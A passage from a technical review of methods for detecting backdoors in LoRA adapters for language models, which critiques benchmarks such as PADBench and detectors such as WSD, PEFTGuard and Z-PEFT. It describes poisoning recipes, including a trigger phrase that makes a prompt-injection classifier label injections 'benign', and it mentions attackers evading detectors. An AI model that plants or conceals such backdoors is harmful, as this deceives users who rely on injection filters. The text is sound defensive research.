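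The Alpaca test is the closest either team comes to measuring transfer between tasks, but it also changes the attack. Neither team reports training a detector on IMDB and testing it on AG News, or the reverse. PADBench already has the adapters for this experiment, although the attacker's output would change with the task.

### Why WSD scores near chance on PADBench

WSD has a mean AUROC of 0.479 over the 12 single-attack transfers and 0.468 in the leave-one-attack-out test. It also does badly on the attacks it was trained on. The table gives its AUROC after training on each of three single attacks, and after training on all the attacks except the one tested.

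| Trained on | InsertSent | RIPPLES | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.464 | 0.603 |
| Syntactic | 0.365 | 0.443 | 0.413 | 0.624 |
| StyleBkd | 0.376 | 0.447 | 0.492 | 0.640 |
| The other three attacks | 0.366 | 0.445 | 0.460 | 0.602 |

The scores hardly depend on the training attack. The detector always scores between 0.60 and 0.64 on StyleBkd and between 0.36 and 0.42 on InsertSent. A detector that had learned from its training examples should at least rank new adapters from the same attack better than chance.

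Pitzalis and colleagues probably tested an early version of WSD with only five statistics, which may explain the low scores. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, describe how this version adds the query, key, value and output updates of layer 21 together:

ΔW = ΔW_q + ΔW_k + ΔW_v + ΔW_o.

They compared each of the five statistics with its mean and standard deviation in 400 clean adapters, reversed the sign for entropy, and mapped the result to a range from 0 to 1. The final score is a weighted sum, with published weights of 0.452 for kurtosis, 0.353 for concentration, 0.097 for the Frobenius norm, 0.056 for the largest singular value and 0.042 for entropy. On their own benchmark of Llama-3.2-3B adapters, this version labelled 97% of the test adapters correctly.

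These weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the score always rises as the update becomes larger or more concentrated. Training only changes how much each statistic counts. If the copy that Pitzalis and colleagues tested works the same way, it can't learn that the backdoored adapters of some attack are less concentrated than clean ones. It would then rank those adapters in the wrong order no matter what it was trained on, as the table shows for InsertSent. The InsertSent result would then also be evidence against the idea that backdoors generally concentrate the update, although only for the combined update in one layer.

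The later version of WSD keeps the four projections separate, calculates 20 numbers and uses logistic regression to set the sign of each coefficient. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say they kept this richer description because a collapsed summary would probably be less robust across base models. Adding the updates together can hide a signal. For example, if the query and value updates each have a single direction of strength 5, and these directions are at right angles, each update has a concentration of 1 but their sum has a concentration of 0.5.

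Training left the key and output matrices unchanged in PADBench's AG News adapters, so their updates are zero. The early version loses no information about these adapters, because the sum of the query and value updates is the complete attention update for the layer. The later version loses half its inputs, because a zero matrix has a largest singular value and norm of 0, and computing its concentration, entropy and kurtosis would require dividing by zero. Anyone who tests the later version on PADBench would have to fit a version with ten inputs.

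Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also designed the early detector for rank 16, whereas the AG News adapters have rank 256. They argued that a backdoor's signal already starts to blend into ordinary training noise at rank 32. The poor scores show that the early WSD is unsuitable for these adapters, but they provide little evidence about how well the current WSD would transfer to a new attack.

WSD's accuracy can look better than its AUROC. With StyleBkd held out, the accuracy was 66.7%, but a detector that flagged every adapter would get the same score because two-thirds of the test set is backdoored.

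### Retraining on a new base model is not transfer

PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT detected backdoors reliably on every language model tested, but both teams trained a separate detector for each model. These results, like WSD's on three base models, are in-domain and don't measure transfer between models.

One obstacle is that the input size depends on the number of layers, the width of the matrices and, for Z-PEFT, the number of attention heads.

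| Base model | Query update | PEFTGuard input | Z-PEFT input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 768 × 768 | 14 million | 6,912 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4096 × 4096 | 1.07 billion | 49,152 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4096 × 4096 | 1.07 billion | 49,152 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5120 × 5120 | 2.10 billion | 76,800 |

To avoid training a new PEFTGuard classifier for every input size, Sun and colleagues shrank the inputs from different base models to a common size and trained one classifier on them. They write that detection remained strong, but give no figures and leave transfer to unknown models for future work.

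Even when inputs from two base models have the same size, their entries may not correspond. Llama and Qwen were trained separately, so row 300 of a matrix in one has no particular relation to row 300 in the other. Z-PEFT partly avoids this problem because spectral statistics don't depend on the order of rows and columns within a matrix, but the order of attention heads is also arbitrary. Averaging each statistic over the heads in a layer would fix this but lose some detail.

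Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B are an easy first test of transfer between base models because their inputs have the same size and PADBench covers both with the same attack. A researcher could run an existing Llama detector on the Qwen adapters without resizing, but neither team reports doing so.

The later WSD study provides some indirect evidence. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged the five WSD statistics over all the matrices in each of 2,104 Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters, giving five numbers per adapter. They standardised these numbers and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of adapters, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity averaged 0.322 for pairs with the same base model and −0.154 for pairs with different ones.

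The base model therefore affects these statistics more than the backdoor does. The negative value arises partly because standardisation centres the data on zero. If three groups of equal size lie equally far from the centre, the directions to their averages must have a mean similarity of −0.5. The gap between the two figures is still informative. For a detector trained on Llama adapters, Gemma inputs would lie in a different region, where its threshold might be meaningless.

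Poisoning shifted the adapters consistently within each model family. Across families, two clean adapters or two poisoned ones were more alike than a clean and a poisoned one, so some of the shift may be common to all three models. A defender could try to isolate this shared part by training clean adapters for the new base model and subtracting their average, which requires no backdoored examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test such a detector.

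### A statistic that fails on a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests the same weight statistics on two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The adapters classify text as benign or as a prompt injection (an attempt to hijack a language model with hidden instructions), and the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the poisoned ones answer "benign". The standard deviation of the update sizes across matrices separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on the 1.5B model. On the 7B model, its AUROC was only 0.645, and none of the 19 statistics in the study exceeded 0.70.

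The threshold from the smaller model, 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, would flag none of the adapters for the larger 7B model, because their highest score was 0.642 × 10⁻⁴. A new threshold wouldn't help much, because one high enough to avoid flagging any clean adapter would miss 11 of the 19 poisoned ones.

A weaker backdoor does not explain this result, because with 15 poisoned training examples the average attack success rate was 96% on the 7B model, compared with 25% for an adapter on the 1.5B model. But these 7B adapters had the same average score as the clean ones, 6.13 × 10⁻⁵. The random seed affected scores much more than poisoning did. Adapters trained with one seed scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, and those trained with another between 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵, almost regardless of how many examples were poisoned. Measured in standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores, poisoning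 shifted the average by about 4 on the 1.5B model and about 0.25 on the 7B model.

With only four clean adapters per model, 0.645 is a rough estimate, but a drop from perfect separation to heavy overlap is unlikely to be chance. The experiment shows that a simple statistic can stop working even within one model family, with the same task, trigger and rank. Not all weight classifiers fail on larger models, though. PEFTGuard reached 99.7% on Llama-2-13B after retraining, using hundreds of labelled adapters and the full updates instead of one statistic.

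A detector that runs the model transferred better in the same study. It adds each of 20 candidate phrases to malicious inputs, measures how often the phrase makes the model answer "benign", and flags the adapter if the highest rate exceeds the average by more than 0.025. This threshold, set on Qwen 1.5B, gave the correct label for all seven Qwen 7B adapters and all four Llama 3.2 1B adapters. The test was fairly easy, because only one adapter for each model was clean and five of the phrases resembled the trigger. But the score is a difference between two rates and has the same meaning for any base model, unlike the size of a weight update.

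## Checking what a high score measures

An AUROC near 1 shows that a classifier can tell two groups of adapters apart, but not that it does so by detecting backdoors. The groups may also differ in their training task, the size of their updates or the software that produced them. Well-chosen test adapters can expose most of these differences, and several of the tests below need only public files.

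### Labels that record poisoned training

Researchers usually label an adapter "backdoored" if they trained it on poisoned data. If the attack failed, the label describes the training data correctly but not the adapter's behaviour. PADBench's AdaLoRA adapters are an extreme case, since their backdoors rarely work but PEFTGuard still learns to detect every adapter labelled "backdoored".

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* gives figures for individual adapters. Its author, Travis Lelle, added different numbers of poisoned examples to a training set for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For each adapter, he measured the attack success rate (ASR) and the standard deviation of the update's size across weight matrices, which earlier sections used as a detector. The standard deviations are again in units of 10⁻⁴.

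| Poisoned examples | ASR | Standard deviation of update sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.024–1.052 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 31% | 1.079 |
| 20 | 73% | 1.085 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 |

The values for 15 and 20 examples are averages over several adapters, and the range in the top row covers four clean adapters. Each of the other poisoned rows is based on a single adapter.

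In the adapters trained with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples, the trigger works no better than on a clean adapter. The weight statistic still flags all three, because they score above the highest clean value, 1.052. Two of them also score above the averages for 15 and 20 examples, where the backdoor works part of the time. The statistic therefore responds to something about poisoned training, but it does not reliably indicate whether the backdoor works.

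Lelle's other detector, which runs the model with candidate trigger phrases, did not flag the adapter trained with five poisoned examples. He counts this as correct because that adapter has no functional backdoor. The two detectors give different results for the same file, and either could be right depending on what the label means. A repository might reasonably reject any file trained on poisoned data, but a user mainly wants to know whether the adapter is dangerous.

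Builders can deal with this by measuring the ASR of every adapter and reporting the detection rate separately for working and failed backdoors. A stricter test compares adapters trained on the same amount of poisoned data, whose ASR can still vary. With 22 poisoned examples, for instance, Lelle's three adapters had an average ASR of 69% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If a detector's score rises with ASR among many such adapters, the score probably measures something related to the backdoor itself.

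"Clean" labels can be wrong too, particularly if a defender collects reference adapters from a public hub instead of training them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warn that contamination of the reference set could degrade detection. A threshold set at the highest clean score is especially sensitive to such contamination. If one unnoticed backdoored adapter scores 0.9 and the truly clean ones score at most 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and the detector misses every backdoored adapter that scores between those values. The highest-scoring "clean" adapters are therefore worth running by hand before setting a threshold.

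### Clean adapters shared between attacks

PADBench's four AG News attacks share one set of 250 clean adapters, and its four IMDB attacks share another, so an attack-transfer test doesn't measure false alarms on unfamiliar clean adapters.

It is a more serious fault to have the same clean files in both the training and test sets. Suppose a researcher randomly splits each attack's 500 adapters separately, in the proportions that Sun and colleagues used. Each split puts 180 of the 250 shared clean adapters in the training set and 50 in the test set. If a classifier were trained on RIPPLES and tested on StyleBkd, about 36 of the 50 clean test adapters would also be in its training set. If it were trained on three attacks, about 49 would be.

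Such an overlap would make false alarms look rarer than they are, because a large network can memorise its training examples. It would also raise the AUROC, since the memorised clean adapters would get very low scores and even a backdoored adapter with a fairly low score would rank above them. Anyone relying on PEFTGuard's attack-transfer results should check the released code for clean adapters that appear in one attack's training set and another's test set.

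Pitzalis and colleagues seem to have avoided the overlap in their test with one attack held out. Their accuracies suggest that the test set had 125 clean adapters. Their training set of 850 would include 750 backdoored adapters from three attacks, leaving 100 clean ones. The two sets would then need 225 clean adapters, and 250 were available, so no file had to be used twice. These counts are inferred from the published numbers, and a list of the files in each set would show whether any were reused.

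Comparing file checksums finds exact duplicates in seconds, but it misses copies of the same adapter saved in a different format or numerical precision. The comparison should therefore also cover the update matrices.

Removing duplicates doesn't test for false alarms on unfamiliar clean adapters, but PADBench makes that test easy. A detector trained on AG News can score the 1,000 clean adapters for IMDB, SQuAD and the two toxic datasets, all with the same base model, PEFT method and rank. Every adapter it flags would be a false alarm. Z-PEFT's many false alarms on the held-out Alpaca adapters suggest that there could be many here too.

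### Clean and poisoned adapters from different tasks

If the clean adapters solve school mathematics problems and the poisoned ones follow general instructions, a classifier can separate them by task. Adapters for different tasks can easily differ in their spectra, so even a classifier with only a few inputs might separate them this way.

The WSD benchmark doesn't rule this out, because it is unclear which task data its poisoned adapters used. The abstract of the first version of the paper by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues can be read to mean that the poisoned and clean adapters used the same eight datasets, but the introduction names those datasets only for the clean adapters. The researchers' public repository, *LoRA Backdoor Detection from Weights Alone*, is the obvious place to check.

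A classifier can score well without detecting backdoors if poisoned and clean adapters tend to be trained on different datasets. Suppose all 100 poisoned calibration adapters were trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, along with 50 of the 400 clean ones. A classifier that detected only whether an adapter was trained on Alpaca would flag every poisoned adapter and 50 clean ones. Its accuracy would be 90% and its AUROC, counting ties as half, would be 0.94.

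The clean test adapters came from four datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K and SQuADv2. If the poisoned adapters came from one of these, task recognition alone can't explain WSD's perfect test scores, because WSD also labelled the clean adapters from that dataset correctly. But if the poisoned adapters came from one of the remaining four datasets, or from a ninth, no clean test adapter would share their task, and a detector that only recognised tasks could get a perfect score.

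A placebo test can measure this risk. The researcher labels the clean adapters for one task "poisoned" and fits the same detector to separate them from the other clean adapters. If the detector succeeds, its inputs contain enough information to recognise a task, and the original result needs a better control. If it fails for every task, the confound is much less likely.

The proper remedy is to train the adapters in pairs. Both adapters in a pair use the same dataset, random subset, seed and settings, but one also receives poisoned examples. PADBench comes fairly close, since both groups in each condition share a task. Researchers can lose this advantage when they combine conditions with different proportions of backdoored adapters, as in Z-PEFT's mixed pool.

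### Update size and the Qwen experiment

Poisoned training can also make the whole update larger simply because it runs for longer. If a builder adds 500 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones and makes three passes through the data in batches of 16, the poisoned adapter takes about 1,969 training steps and the clean one 1,875. Training until the attack works can also add steps. A detector could then be measuring how long each adapter trained instead of whether it has a backdoor.

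Lelle's experiment, published in May 2026, is the best available test of size as a signal because it fixes the number of steps. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the clean training set for the prompt-injection classifiers has 546 examples. To poison it, Lelle copied randomly chosen injection examples, put the trigger phrase in front of each copy, changed its label to "benign" and added the copies to the original data.

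The main comparison has 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Four are clean, each with a different seed. The other 30 were trained on data containing 15 to 24 poisoned examples, with three seeds for each number. The seed determines the adapter's starting weights, the order of the data and which examples are poisoned. All 34 adapters have rank 16 and change the same 196 matrices. Each was trained at the same learning rate for 200 steps of 16 examples, which makes 3,200 examples, or nearly six passes through the data.

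Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each matrix's update by the square root of its number of entries, so that matrices of different shapes could be compared. He then summarised these sizes, and some spectral measures, in 19 statistics per adapter. Several of the size-based statistics worked extremely well.

| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of size over all matrices | 1.000 |
| Average size in the MLP layers | 0.992 |
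| Ratio of average attention size to average MLP size | 0.992 |
| Average size over all matrices | 0.983 |
| Average size in the attention layers | 0.900 |
| Measures of spectral concentration | 0.52–0.64 |

Four clean and 30 poisoned adapters form 120 clean-poisoned pairs, so an AUROC of 0.992 means that one pair was in the wrong order. Chance is not a plausible explanation. If a statistic were unrelated to poisoning, the probability that all 30 poisoned adapters would score above all four clean ones is 1 in 46,376, which is still small after accounting for the 19 statistics tried. The adapters are not fully independent because the same three seeds recur, but for the same reason the seeds can't explain the difference.

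The lower entropy of the poisoned adapters' MLP updates, described earlier, fits the idea that a backdoor concentrates the update in a few directions, so Lelle's conclusion that the results decisively reject this idea is too strong. The experiment does show that the update's size can be a better signal than its concentration, which is the reverse of what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found on their benchmark.

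The separation was also narrower than Lelle suggests. The lowest poisoned value is 1.062 and the highest clean value is 1.052, a gap of 0.010. The clean values span 0.028, nearly three times the gap, yet Lelle writes that the gap is about an order of magnitude relative to that spread. A clean adapter that differs only slightly from these four could easily cross the threshold. Changing the rank from 16 to 32 moved the clean values by about 0.22, more than 20 times the gap, and changes in training length or learning rate might matter as much.

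Lelle acknowledges that a threshold set from four clean adapters describes those four, not the wider population, and that thresholds would probably rise with a larger sample. He didn't vary the target matrices, optimiser settings or training length, and he names a broader set of clean adapters as the most important extension. The core experiment also covers only one task, one dataset and one base model, and the experiment's best statistic did poorly on the 7B version of Qwen.

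The pattern was different in a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, where the average update size separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly and the standard deviation of sizes had an AUROC of 0.556. But the test had only three adapters of each kind. With groups that small, an irrelevant statistic has a 10% chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so about two of 19 such statistics would do so by luck. Four did, and three of those were averages of overlapping sets of update sizes.

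### Does the extra size come from the backdoor?

In a second experiment, Lelle fed the same 30 triggered inputs to one clean and one poisoned adapter. As the poisoned model ran, he replaced the output of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with the clean model's output. If the backdoor depends on those matrices, the attack should fail. Without any replacement, it succeeded on 73% of the inputs.

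| Matrix | Average growth in poisoned adapters | Lowest ASR after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 0.40% | 46.7% |
| Gate (MLP) | 2.91% | 10.0% |
| Down (MLP) | 1.87% | 3.3% |

The two MLP matrices grew more than the value matrix and mattered more to the backdoor, so the growth is probably not just an accident of training. But the matrix that grew most was not the one the attack depended on most. The experiment used only one pair of adapters, and it can't show how much of the growth would also result from a harmless change to the data.

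To find out, a builder needs clean adapters that were also trained on extra examples. Lelle trained his clean adapters on only the original 546 examples, and he reports no adapters trained on the trigger phrase with ordinary labels. The missing comparison has four groups, each with 20 added copies of injection examples.

| Text of the added copies | Label | What the adapter learns from them |
|---|---|---|
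| Unchanged | Injection | Nothing new |
| With the trigger phrase | Injection | To ignore the phrase |
| Unchanged | Benign | Contradictory labels for the same text |
| With the trigger phrase | Benign | The backdoor |

If the second group scores as high as the fourth, the statistic responds to unfamiliar text. If the third group scores as high, it responds to labelling errors, which are common in honest datasets. The statistic is specific to backdoors only if the fourth group scores clearly higher than the other three. Fifty adapters per group would require 200 short training runs on a small model. The same design would work for PADBench's style attack, with the second group trained on biblical text labelled with the correct news categories.

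### A norm-only baseline

Every detector should also compete with a baseline that knows only the size of each update. The Frobenius norm is cheap to compute from the adapter's two thin matrices:

‖BA‖² = trace[(BᵀB)(AAᵀ)],

where both matrices in the product are only r × r. A PADBench adapter for Llama-2-7B that changes the query and value projections has 64 updates and therefore 64 norms. The researcher fits a logistic regression to these numbers, using the same training and test adapters as for the full detector. If the baseline scores 0.99, a perfect score from PEFTGuard's billion inputs is much less impressive.

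The opposite test removes size from the input. PEFTGuard would receive each update divided by its norm, while Z-PEFT would drop the 11 statistics per head that grow with the update and keep the five that describe only the shape of the spectrum. Pitzalis and colleagues found that norms contributed less to Z-PEFT's scores than shape did, but they did not retrain the detector without the norms. Since many of the statistics overlap, only retraining can show how much Z-PEFT depends on size.

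Size alone is unlikely to explain a high score. On the WSD benchmark, the norm of a single projection had an average AUROC of at most 0.61, far below WSD's perfect score. This may not hold for PADBench, whose adapters change only attention matrices in most conditions. In Lelle's experiment, those matrices grew less than the MLP ones.

Matching the number of training steps is essential for finding out what a detector measures, but it makes the benchmark less realistic, because people who upload clean adapters use many different training lengths and learning rates. A builder therefore needs a matched set to identify the signal and a clean set with varied training settings to check whether the signal still distinguishes backdoored adapters. A size statistic could do well on the matched set and still be useless on a public hub.

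### One training pipeline and one payload

All the adapters in a benchmark may also share properties that its builders never thought to vary, such as the software version, numerical precision or prompt template. A detector can rely on these properties without anyone noticing, because the training and test adapters share them. The fault appears only when the detector is tested on adapters made by someone else.

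PADBench's AG News transfer tests change the trigger but always use "World" as the payload (the attacker's chosen output), so a detector could also succeed by recognising adapters that favour "World". Poisoning may create this preference by changing the balance of labels in the training data. A balanced set of 10,000 news items has 2,500 in each category. If all 500 poisoned items come from the other three categories, relabelling them raises "World" to 3,000, or 30% of the set. The detector might then flag a clean adapter trained on data with slightly more world news.

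Two more sets of adapters would expose this. The first is clean adapters trained on news with 30% "World" items, all labelled correctly. The second is backdoored adapters with "Sports" as the target, which a detector trained on "World" backdoors should still catch.

WSD's benchmark has the same limitation, because its poisoned adapters apparently all write "HACKED". Lelle also trained three Qwen adapters with a second trigger, a false claim of administrator approval. He reports their behavior but not their weight statistics, so it is unknown whether update size would reveal them.

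Testing on independently made adapters is the best way to check for all these habits together. The gated collection of 360 adapters described earlier includes 60 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct that change only the query and value matrices. Twenty are clean, 20 produce toxic text and 20 refuse to answer. Testing a detector trained on PADBench's Llama-3-8B adapters on these 60 would show whether it works on adapters from another team's pipeline, and the refusal adapters would add a new payload. If PADBench used plain Llama-3-8B rather than the Instruct version, the base model would also differ, and a failure would be harder to interpret.

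Running a detector on public downloads is a further check, even without labels. Suppose it flags 300 of 1,000 popular adapters. It is hard to believe that nearly a third of them have backdoors, so most of the flags are probably false alarms. This test can't measure how many backdoors the detector catches, but it does include clean adapters that people actually use, and no benchmark can fully reproduce their variety.

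### Attackers who know the detector

The checks so far assume that the attacker isn't trying to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against five kinds of deliberate evasion and describe its robustness as high. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested against such an attacker, and both say so.

Changing an adapter's weights to evade a detector can also damage the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect this trade-off for WSD but give no measurements. A useful robustness test therefore reports how many adapters escape detection, along with their ASR and clean accuracy. Missing an adapter that keeps its full ASR is a serious failure of the detector, but the attacker has not succeeded if the backdoor no longer works.

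*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, even one with full access to the weights. However, the proof covers models built on random features, which are far simpler than language models and their adapters.
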